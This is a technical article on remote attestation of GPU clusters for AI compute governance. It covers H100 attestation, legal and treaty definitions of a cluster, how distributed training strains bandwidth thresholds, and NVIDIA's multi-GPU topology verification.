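# Collective attestation of GPU clusters and their interconnect topology

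## What a cluster would have to prove, and to whom

In remote attestation, a computing device sends signed evidence of its identity and software to a distant party, which checks the evidence before trusting the device. Engineers designed the procedure for single machines, such as a laptop joining a company network or a server about to receive medical records. But developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators (processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of them graphics processing units, or GPUs) that they run as though they were one computer. Some researchers who study how to govern AI have therefore begun to ask whether such a computer could attest, as a whole, to which chips belong to it, how many there are, and which of them share fast links. A procedure that covers many devices in one run and yields one result is called collective attestation.

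### One GPU

Every collective attestation scheme builds on the procedure for attesting a single device. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out that procedure for NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA documents little of the GPU's internals, so they had to reconstruct much of the procedure by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key, called the device identity key, into fuses on the GPU's silicon. The key is unique to the chip, nobody can rewrite it, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device. Hardware and keys like these make up the device's root of trust, on which every later signature depends.

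At each start-up, code in read-only memory loads and authenticates the GPU's firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, so altered firmware gives the GPU a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, linking the two keys.

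Next the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The GPU puts the nonce into its report and signs the report with the attestation key, as described in *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI computing. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good report and replay it later from a machine with doctored firmware. The rest of the H100's report consists of 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component or configuration, and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

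The verifier first checks a chain of five certificates that runs from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a chain ending in a root the attacker chose. It also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. If the chain is valid, the verifier checks the signature on the report, reads the driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements for those versions, and compares them with the measurements in the report. The GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the verifier's output, such as whether the nonce matched and whether the measurements did.

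*RFC 9334*, a 2023 document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body behind most internet standards), defines the attester as the device that produces evidence, the verifier as the party that appraises it, and the relying party as the one that acts on the result. An endorser vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the correct measurements. For its own GPUs, NVIDIA fills both of these supporting roles and also offers to be the verifier through its remote attestation service. A relying party that uses this convenient service therefore trusts NVIDIA for the keys, the reference values, the revocation list and the verdict.

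RFC 9334 covers devices composed of other devices. Its example is a large router with many slots, each of them an attester, where one main slot collects the evidence of the others and adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole. This is close to what a cluster needs, but it relies on a single lead attester for the layout. That is reasonable inside a box that one manufacturer assembled, but much less so in a building that the operator wired.

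### From chip to data centre

In NVIDIA's current large system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, a rack holds 18 servers with four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs) each, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт*.

Two networks join the GPUs. The scale-up network, NVIDIA's NVLink, runs inside the rack and connects each GPU to the other 71 through switch chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported that NVIDIA recently lowered NVLink's published speed from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second for each GPU and from 260 to 216 for the rack. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* notes that these figures add up both directions, so each GPU gets 1.5 terabytes per second each way.

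The scale-out network, which is InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the racks. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1.6 tera*bits* per second for each GPU, or 0.2 terabytes, and network speeds by convention count one direction only. So a Rubin GPU can send data to a neighbour in its rack about seven and a half times as fast as to a GPU across the hall. (TechRadar adds that the same edit raised the scale-out figure by 12.5% in most configurations, which would bring the ratio a little under seven.) The gap was larger in the previous generation, for which StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists 1.8 terabytes per second within the rack and 800 gigabits per second between racks, a ratio of nine by the same calculation.

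Large clusters combine many racks. Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* describes a 16-rack design with 1,152 GPUs, and NVIDIA is working on a Japanese installation of 27,500 GPUs. If that installation consists entirely of NVL72 racks, it needs about 382 of them, and only about one in 390 of its roughly 378 million pairs of GPUs shares a rack. Engineers call the whole pattern of connections the topology. It is a graph whose nodes are accelerators and switches and whose edges are links, each with a bandwidth.

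### Three claims

Let C be the set of chips that really work together, and S the set that the operator reports. There are three things the operator might try to prove, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The chips in S are members of the cluster, so S is a subset of C.
2. There are N of them.
3. Particular pairs of devices have a link between them of at least bandwidth B.

A natural first approach is to run the single-GPU procedure on each GPU. Suppose an operator answers a verifier's challenge with 1,152 valid reports, each from a different identity key. If nobody has extracted a key from a chip, the reports show that 1,152 genuine GPUs exist, that they run approved firmware, and that they were all switched on after the verifier chose its nonce.

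These 1,152 reports do not establish the first claim, though. The verifier's checks would come out the same whether the GPUs were in sixteen racks on one fast network or in one rack in each of sixteen cities, with the challenges relayed over the internet. That is because the verifier compares each measurement with a value that NVIDIA publishes for every card of that model and firmware version, and such a value cannot depend on one card's neighbours. The reports would also still be valid if another 10,000 undisclosed GPUs were running on the same network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) similarly argues that vendor attestation leaves open where a machine physically is.

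Existing designs go somewhat further than attesting GPUs individually. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) covers machines rented from untrusted operators. In its design, each server embeds the report on all its attached GPUs in a statement signed by its CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential GPU servers, likewise has the verifier check the CPU and GPU evidence together. This binds a handful of GPUs to one CPU, but each server still needs a separate proof unless a multi-GPU product extends the binding across part or all of a rack.

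The count involves two claims, that the cluster has at least N chips and that it has at most N. The first follows once membership is proven, provided every key belongs to a separate chip. The second requires S and C to be the same set, and a chip that signs nothing leaves no evidence of whether it is present. The second claim is an exception to the ordering above because it is harder to prove than anything else on the list, and signatures alone cannot prove it.

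A cluster's links are harder to prove than its membership because no single component has information about the whole topology. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a server's CPU has information about its own network interfaces but may have none about the wider topology, and that network cards and switches get information only about the devices directly attached to them. Someone has to combine this partial information and can leave some of it out.

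### The customer and the inspector

How much any of this matters depends on who is asking. A cloud customer wants the GPUs it rents to be genuine and run unmodified firmware, and it wants nobody else to read its data. It does not trust the operator. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the adversary may control the server's operating system, tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, reflash the GPU's firmware, or pull the card out. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. It also excludes refusal of service, since whoever controls the server can always stop a GPU from answering.

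Both exclusions make sense for a customer. A provider is unlikely to take expensive chips apart to spy on one client, and if a GPU stops responding, the customer sends its data elsewhere. The customer also doesn't care how many other GPUs the provider owns. If it worries about the number of GPUs, it worries about getting fewer than it paid for.

The problem changes when the verifier is a regulator or the other party to a treaty instead of a customer. The operator owns the chips, has them for years, and may have a great deal to hide. A customer can treat a silent card as an outage, but a regulator has to consider that the operator may not want it counted. The operator could also destroy a few hundred GPUs learning how to extract keys, at a small fraction of the cost of a large cluster. And the regulator worries that there are too many chips, not too few.

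The standard advice does not carry over well either. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device opens up a number of attacks, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but distrust those that others own. They suggest that the owner run its own endorser or register its devices' keys directly with the verifier. That works when the owner and verifier are on the same side, but here they are opponents.

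Verification gets harder if the verifier also distrusts whoever designed or made the chips, as either side might under an agreement between the United States and China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US think tank RAND, counts untrusted supply chains and untrusted surroundings among the severe unsolved problems of verification by on-chip features. It also finds the track record of such features mixed at best, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be patched, and the paper roughly estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardises much of this hardware, similarly concludes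 that checking vendor certificates, serial numbers and software versions is valuable to a cloud customer, but that a hash of code nobody outside has examined is meaningless if a state compels the provider to install compromised software.

Verifying a cluster's configuration is hardly a problem if its operator is honest. O'Gara and colleagues note that cluster management software already exposes rich information about configuration, and that this would be the easiest source for a friendly actor. But a dishonest operator controls that software, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could enforce limits securely.

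### Why anyone wants the claims

The main reason to attest a cluster collectively is that operators could otherwise report selectively. Suppose each chip had a secure meter that signed a statement of how much computation it had done, and a rule applied to training runs above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110. If an operator spread a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations evenly over 30,000 chips but submitted statements from only 18,000 of them, the signed total would be 0.9 × 10^26, below the threshold, even though every signature was genuine. O'Gara and colleagues argue more generally that developers can conceal part of what they did unless the verifier understands how the cluster was configured and which devices it included. They also raise the possibility of limiting how many chips an unauthorised actor can connect. Enforcing such a limit would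 require the same information.

Baker and colleagues give a treaty verifier two tasks, checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Cluster attestation helps mostly with the first task, and with checking that known data centres are fully accounted for. Baker and colleagues rely on other methods, including whistleblowers and national intelligence, to detect hidden data centres.

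*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) says it would be useful to verify which AI chips are part of the same cluster. In its discussion of remote attestation for disaggregated machines (computers assembled from separate units), it lists as an open question how attestation could do this, or handle devices of different kinds. It suggests Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source designs for roots of trust, as starting points. For the related problem of showing that many chips sit in one data centre, it suggests a computational puzzle that only co-located machines could finish in time, or chips that attest to one another directly. The closest thing to government demand it cites is a 2023 request from the US export-control agency for ideas on technical ways to stop controlled chips from being used together in large numbers to train models of concern.

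Reuel and colleagues found that confidential computing mostly did not extend across several accelerators, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes multi-GPU systems that encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs and let a remote party check the CPU's and the GPU's evidence together. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to the NVLink 6 switch chip and to recent network cards, and IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows that NVIDIA publishes reference values for cards and switches as well as GPUs. A verifier can therefore now challenge much of the equipment along the path between two accelerators, unlike with the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested. However, the attestation NVIDIA describes for the switch and the cards covers the authenticity and integrity of each device.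 In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed as an open question how to combine such checks into an architecture that verifies the number of connected chips.

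## What counts as one cluster when training spans buildings and sites

All three claims depend on the set C, the chips that really work together, and attesting that a chip belongs to C requires a rule for where C ends. When training stays inside one hall, the rule hardly matters, because the walls, the network and the operator's job all enclose roughly the same chips. When a run uses several buildings, these boundaries enclose different sets of chips, and an operator who wants to stay under a threshold can pick the boundary that best serves that aim.

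### The wording in law and in draft treaties

The best-known definition comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The order left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, but supplied three tests to use in the meantime:

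- A cluster is "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- The machines in it are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". If A has such a connection to B, and B to C, then all three belong together, even if A and C share no cable.
- As a whole, it has "a theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the capacity test corresponds to roughly 101,000 H100s. The order did not specify a precision, and counting 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast, would halve that number.

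The order uses the same wording in its rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model counted as potentially useful for malicious hacking only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* ran on a cluster that met the three tests. If a customer split the run between two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, each site would have had a capacity of about 0.6 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. Neither site would have met the capacity test on that count, so the run would have fallen outside the condition however large it was.

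In September 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed a definition (Federal Register, 2024) that dropped the co-location test and raised the networking speed to more than 300 Gbit/s. It kept the 10^20 figure but specified "without sparsity", which excludes a hardware shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and inflates advertised speeds. The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

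AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. A statutory note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that on 20 January 2025 Executive Order 14148 revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

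Draft treaties set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are "physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between separate servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". An operator can avoid this definition of a networked cluster only by meeting none of the three conditions, whereas failing any one test was enough to avoid the executive order's definition.

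*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Two of the four regulate systems by computing speed, starting at 10^17 operations per second in one and 10^18 in the other, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. They prohibit systems above 10^19 and 10^20, respectively. A system's speed is the sum of its chips' speeds, so comparing it with a threshold requires deciding which chips to count.

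### Clusters as components of a graph

The connection tests become easier to compare when written as a rule on the topology. Give every link e a bandwidth b(e) and every chip v a computing speed p(v), with switches counting as zero. Then:

1. Choose a bandwidth B and delete every link with b(e) ≤ B.
2. Call each connected component of the remaining graph a cluster. (A connected component is a largest possible group of nodes in which a path leads from any node to any other.)
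3. The threshold rule applies to a cluster if the speeds of its chips add up to more than P.

The Commerce proposal uses this rule with B = 300 Gbit/s and P = 10^20 operations per second. The executive order had B = 100 Gbit/s and also excluded every link that left the data centre. The superintelligence draft has B = 25 Gbit/s and P = 16 H100s, and it also counts chips that share a site or a workload as one cluster, whatever the links between them.

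The Commerce proposal raised the bandwidth threshold B, which removes links and so can only split clusters. It also allowed links between sites, which can only merge them. Whether it would have covered more or fewer clusters than the order therefore depends on how fast the lines between data centres are.

Suppose an operator has two buildings with 8,000 GPUs each, joined by 1.6 Tbit/s of fibre. Inside each building, every GPU has an 800 Gbit/s connection to the scale-out network. Under the rule, the two buildings count as one cluster of 16,000 GPUs at any of the three thresholds.

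But if all 8,000 GPUs in one building send data to the other building at once, each gets 1.6 Tbit/s ÷ 8,000 = 200 Mbit/s, which is 1/4,000 of the speed of its connection to its own building's network. The whole cable carries only as much as one Rubin GPU's scale-out connection. The transitive rule doesn't account for this because it only requires each link on a path to be fast enough, regardless of how many chips share it.

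The result also depends on what counts as a link. Operators usually build a 1.6 Tbit/s connection from several slower lines. If this one uses eight lines of 200 Gbit/s, and a regulator compares each line with the Commerce threshold of 300 Gbit/s, the buildings count as two clusters. With sixteen lines of exactly 100 Gbit/s, they also count as two under the executive order's figure. An operator could therefore avoid the single-cluster classification by splitting the connection into more, slower lines. The superintelligence draft closes this gap by adding up the bandwidth between servers, and any rule that operators will try to evade needs to do something similar.

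Without a co-location test, the rule can also group far too many accelerators together. A cloud company may connect its data centres with lines much faster than 300 Gbit/s, mostly to carry customers' traffic. Read literally, the transitive rule then counts all the company's accelerators as one cluster, including those that have never worked on the same task. The phrase "data center networking" in the Commerce proposal might have prevented this, but the proposal's list of definitions does not explain it.

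A revised rule could count a network as one cluster only if, for every way of cutting it in two, the bandwidth between the parts divided by the number of chips in the smaller part exceeds some minimum. The example would score 200 Mbit/s per chip and could count as two clusters. But an operator can lower this score by adding idle chips. Another 8,000 unused GPUs in each building would halve it to 100 Mbit/s, although the original 16,000 could cooperate as well as before. The score is also a poor guide to whether the two buildings can train a model together.

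### How much bandwidth joint training needs

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give each building a complete copy of the model and different data to process. After every step, the chips in each building use the fast internal network to combine their results into one update. Only that update has to cross to the other building. Its size depends on the number of parameters in the model (the numbers that training adjusts), so adding chips to a building does not add traffic between the buildings.

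For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, the update is 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 terabits, and takes four seconds to cross the 1.6 Tbit/s cable with both buildings sending at once. If each training step needs ten seconds of computation and the chips wait for the exchange, they compute for ten seconds out of every fourteen, or 71% of the time. They are idle for the other 29%, a much smaller loss than one might expect from the factor of 4,000.

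The buildings can cut the loss by exchanging updates less often. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy for many steps, and the sites then combine the changes. If D is the size of the update, W the bandwidth between the sites, t the duration of a step and H the number of steps between exchanges, the share of time the chips spend computing is

Ht / (Ht + D/W).

For the model above, the formula gives these shares:

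| Bandwidth between sites | Exchange every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Tbit/s (the example) | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 300 Gbit/s (Commerce proposal) | 32% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 Gbit/s (executive order) | 14% | 61% | 94% |
| 25 Gbit/s (superintelligence draft) | 4% | 28% | 80% |

These figures cover only the time spent waiting. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the same number of operations may improve the model less than it would in one hall. Only experiments can determine that loss, which tends to grow with H. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the sites send every update in full, and compressing updates to a quarter of their size would cut the waiting time to a quarter.

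Distance matters much less than bandwidth. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so a site 1,000 kilometres away adds about ten milliseconds to a round trip, which is negligible when a training step takes ten seconds. If the operator exchanges updates rarely enough, two sites in different countries can work together almost as well as two neighbouring buildings with the same bandwidth between them. The networking speeds in the American definitions identify sites that could train step by step as one machine, but sites with slower links could still train a model together by exchanging updates less often.

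Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres effectively act as one. They suggested that several facilities of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. They did not measure this, but their argument about incentives does not depend on the exact efficiency. Without restrictions, they expect large runs to happen in a few large data centres because that is more efficient. Under a treaty that prohibits large runs, a cheater would accept a good deal of inefficiency to avoid detection. How AI companies normally train is therefore a poor guide to where a verifier should draw the boundary of a cluster.

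Koopmanschap and Barten list the superintelligence draft's limit on training as 10^24 operations in total. Sixteen H100s at their full theoretical speed would need two years to reach it, which is presumably why the draft allows groups of that size. But nine such groups could reach it in 81 days if they cooperated perfectly, and a cheater who lost half that efficiency would still need less than six months. The draft's clause about chips "networked to perform workloads together" would make the nine groups one covered cluster. To apply it, however, a verifier would have to find out about the shared workload, and a bandwidth threshold would not help if the groups exchanged updates over ordinary internet connections.

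Koopmanschap and Barten conclude more broadly that all combinations of chips above the threshold need monitoring, and that low-bandwidth training makes any given threshold harder to maintain because the same amount of computing can run on distributed hardware. This comes close to abandoning clusters as the unit of control and counting every chip, as a chip registry does. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

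### Sites, jobs, keys and models

Bandwidth is only one way to draw the boundary. There are at least four others.

A *physical site* is the easiest for an inspector to check, because they can walk through the building, count the chips and install cameras. Remote checks are weaker. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but the round-trip times for two buildings a kilometre apart differ by only about a hundredth of a millisecond. Such a check could distinguish Texas from Singapore, but would struggle to distinguish neighbouring buildings on a campus. The executive order's cluster tests also left open the legal question of whether several buildings on a campus are "a single datacenter".

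A *scheduler's job* is the set of chips that the cluster's management software has assigned to one task. It reflects actual use more closely than any network diagram, and cloud companies already record much of the data for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this monitoring as currently deployable, but notes that the records do not extend across providers or cover privately owned machines. One training run can appear as several jobs if a customer splits it between providers, or if an operator with its own data centre splits it into jobs that exchange updates through shared files. A dishonest operator could also falsify the records, because it controls the scheduler.

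Defining a cluster as the chips that *share encryption keys* makes its boundary harder for the operator to redraw. The boundary then depends on which devices can decrypt the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections between components could help to verify how a cluster is configured. Shared keys alone provide little information about speed, though, and a server that legitimately receives decrypted data could pass it to a machine outside the group. A fixed set adds a limit on speed by letting each chip exchange data at high bandwidth only with a predefined group. Scher and Thiergart give an example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and only enough outside bandwidth to serve a model's answers to users.

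The widest definition covers all chips that contributed to one model, even if they were never connected or switched on at the same time. This matches rules that set thresholds for total training computation, such as the executive order's 10^26 operations or the EU AI Act's 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Ansari observes that the American, European and British regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to detect a run spread across reporting boundaries.

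### Which rule can use which definition

Most of the confusion comes from using one definition of "cluster" for every rule. The pairing below gives each rule the boundary that matches what it is meant to control.

| Definition | Rule that can use it | What an attestation would have to contain | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical site | Reporting or inspecting large installations | Identity and computing speed of each chip, with evidence of its location | Splitting chips between sites |
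| Graph component | Limiting how much computing power can work as one fast machine | Identities, links with their bandwidths, and evidence that no other fast link leaves the group | Thin links, infrequent exchanges |
| Scheduler's job | Cloud companies reporting on customers' training runs | Job and customer identity, chips used and for how long, and evidence of the scheduler's software | Several jobs or several providers |
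| Shared keys | Limiting which chips may join a group | Identities of the key holders, and evidence that each chip refuses fast traffic without the key | Relaying decrypted data |
| Contribution to one model | Limiting the total training of a model | Signed counts of operations, each tied to the model before and after the work | Leaving out part of the work |

In the last row, each chip or group of chips would sign the number of operations it had performed, a hash of the model it started from and a hash of the model it produced. The verifier could use these statements to trace the finished model back to its start and add up the operations. If several sites had combined their copies of the model, the verifier would have to trace each copy. It could detect a step missing from the middle because the hashes would not match. But the hashes would still match if an operator omitted the earliest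 steps and presented a partly trained model as the starting point, so the verifier would also need evidence that the starting point was random.

Under the graph definition, proving that a group of devices is connected takes far less evidence than proving that it is isolated. To show that N devices, switches included, form one component, an operator needs evidence for only N − 1 links, chosen so that they reach every device. A regulator enforcing a size limit also needs to know that the component includes no other devices. That requires a statement about every fast port on every device, showing that the port leads to another listed device or carries no fast traffic. In a cluster of Rubin GPUs, omitting a single GPU's scale-out connection from these statements could hide a cable as fast as the one between the two buildings in the example.

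## Attesting the GPUs and switches of one rack together

The graph definition requires a statement about every fast port on every device. NVIDIA already sells a server whose GPUs and switch chips can provide part of that statement, because each signs a report that can identify the devices at the other end of its links. The server has only eight GPUs, compared with 72 in a current rack, but it shows how a verifier can check GPUs and their switches together.

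### Eight GPUs and four switches

The server is the HGX H100, or the similar H200, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Each of the eight GPUs on its board has 18 NVLink connections, all to NVSwitch chips and none directly to another GPU. According to NVIDIA's guide (2019, last revised September 2026), each GPU has four links to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. The board therefore has 144 links between GPUs and switches.

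The GPUs cannot exchange data over these links until software sets up the routes. On Hopper servers, a privileged program called Fabric Manager configures the routing among the switches' ports, works with the driver to initialise the GPUs and monitors the links for errors. In some configurations it also divides the GPUs into partitions, groups whose members may exchange data over NVLink. On next-generation Blackwell servers, a second program called the NVLink Subnet Manager writes the switches' routing tables, and Fabric Manager handles the GPU side. Whoever runs Fabric Manager therefore controls which of the GPUs wired together at the factory can exchange data over those links.

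NVIDIA's original form of confidential computing treats the NVLink connections and switches as untrusted, so GPUs have to encrypt data before sending it over them and decrypt it on arrival. The GPU's copy engine, the unit that moves data, does this work, and routing data through it adds latency. To improve performance, NVIDIA removed the NVLink encryption in a mode called Protected PCIe, which still encrypts data traveling between the CPU and the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection inside servers.

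Since the switches now handle readable data, a verifier has to check them as well as the GPUs. The operator also has to assign all eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU shields from the rest of the server. Otherwise, two tenants could have readable data on the same switches.

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, Yifan-Tan asked whether a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted traffic. Someone replied that this was possible, but that the attacker would need an NVLink protocol analyser, which is probably hard to obtain, and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The modification might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

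That is some comfort to a cloud customer. A regulator has no objection to the operator reading its own data, but a plain-text link uses no keys, so it provides no cryptographic tie between the devices at its two ends.

### The verifier's steps

NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* documents a tool that checks such a server in sixteen steps, which come down to seven:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches on the machine.
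2. It checks that each of them is configured for confidential computing.
3. It collects a signed report from each GPU. Either a program on the machine or NVIDIA's remote attestation service then verifies the reports.
4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
5. It compares the results for each device with a policy, a file of rules that the results must satisfy.
6. It checks the topology.
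7. It puts the GPUs into the "ready" state.

In the sample run from NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. The run ends with a table of five results: the GPU and switch pre-checks, the GPU and switch attestations, and the topology check. Users cannot change the built-in policy.

Running the tool requires root privileges (full control of the machine's operating system) because it sets the GPUs to ready. The driver accepts no work until then, which protects customers from sending data to unchecked GPUs. But according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can also set this state by hand, so the ready state does not prove to anyone else that the verification ran.

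A regulator would not want the operator to choose the nonces or report the result. The newer version of the tool, described in NVIDIA's *Architecture*, can load evidence from a file, so the regulator could send its own nonces, have the operator collect the twelve reports, and run the checks on its own computer.

### What the topology check compares

In its descriptions of the tool, NVIDIA says only that the topology check confirms that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration". According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, the verified results for a switch can include its own identifier and those of the GPUs it connects to. NVIDIA's list for GPUs has a matching field for the switches that each GPU connects to. These fields suggest that the check compares the connections reported for the switches with those reported for the GPUs.

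Let G be the set of GPUs that sent reports and W the set of switches that did. Let N(g) be the switches that GPU g lists, and M(w) the GPUs that switch w lists. A full check would require that

- N(g) = W for every GPU g, and
- M(w) = G for every switch w.

With eight GPUs and four switches, this covers 32 pairs of devices, each confirmed from both ends.

The second condition helps detect a withheld GPU report, which GPU signatures alone cannot do. If the operator withholds the report of one GPU whose links are active, G has seven members but each switch still lists eight, so the check fails. The operator could hide the GPU only by disconnecting it, altering the switches' firmware or withholding the whole server.

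Trusting these lists mostly means trusting NVIDIA. Its remote service produces the same results as the local verifier from the submitted evidence alone, so the identifiers almost certainly come from the signed reports. Their accuracy therefore depends on the firmware of the GPUs and switches, and Fabric Manager and the operator's other software cannot alter them without breaking the signatures. The lists of fields do not show how a GPU obtains the identifier of the switch at the other end of a link. If the switch transmits it, a device imitating the switch could transmit the same one. Whether a test of the link itself can rule this out is a separate problem.

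An outside verifier would run into several smaller obstacles:

- Both neighbour fields are optional, and only version 3.0 of the format has them. The verifier's documentation gives version 2.0 as the default, so the regulator would have to ask for the newer one.
- The fields appear to identify devices, not individual links. If so, a GPU with one working link to each switch would produce the same list as a GPU with all 18, and the lists would be no evidence of bandwidth.
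- The switch format has a field for the switch's own identifier of this type, but the GPU format has no field with the corresponding label. It does have a general device identifier. If the two numbers differ, a regulator could not match the switches' lists to particular GPUs from the published fields alone, although it could still check that all four switches list the same eight.

The regulator could also use its own policy instead of the tool's built-in one. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains that users of the underlying software can write their own rules in a policy language called Rego. These rules receive a single list with the results for every GPU and switch, so they could check the two conditions above directly.

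### The switch trays of a rack

In a rack, the NVSwitch chips sit in separate units called switch trays. NVIDIA's attestation guide describes the trays of the GB200 generation, which combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. Each tray has six parts that sign evidence:

| Attesting part | What it measures | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware | SPDM |
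| Root of trust for the FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits | The configuration of the FPGA's circuits | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the tray's own CPU | The CPU's start-up firmware | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the first NVSwitch | The switch's firmware | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the second NVSwitch | The switch's firmware | SPDM |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | The operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings | TPM quote |

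SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard that lets one component request certificates and signed measurements from another. A TPM is a separate security chip found in many computers, and its quote is a signed statement of the measurements it has stored. All six parts hash their measurements with SHA-384 and sign them with ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve signature scheme.

The management controller, a small computer for administering the tray remotely, collects the five SPDM reports. A verifier logs in to it over a dedicated network port, supplies a nonce and retrieves the reports. The verifier can also request them through the switch's operating system, which is the only source of the TPM quote. If a request made that way doesn't include a nonce, the controller generates one, and a regulator should reject the resulting reports because they could be replays.

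A GB200 rack with 72 GPUs produces at least 126 signed reports, one from each GPU and six from each of its nine switch trays. If the 36 CPUs in the compute trays also sign one each, the total rises to 162. Each additional attesting part per compute tray adds 18 more, one for each tray. For example, one attesting network card per GPU would bring the total to 234. With everything included, the rack probably produces more than 200 reports. The eight-GPU Hopper server produces twelve, not counting its CPUs.

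The larger number does not necessarily make the topology clearer. Each of the six parts in the table provides evidence about software or settings in its own tray. The guide's description of the switch evidence covers firmware and does not mention the GPUs that a switch connects to. Going by this description, a verifier with all 54 reports from the switch trays could confirm that 18 genuine switch chips run approved firmware, but would have nothing like M(w) to compare with the GPUs.

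### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin add

Confidential computing can now cover several GPUs at once. Hopper gained this support with Protected PCIe, and Blackwell gained it later. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine in confidential mode. The Blackwell benchmarking paper from 2026 describes newer systems that support several GPUs with encrypted NVLink traffic.

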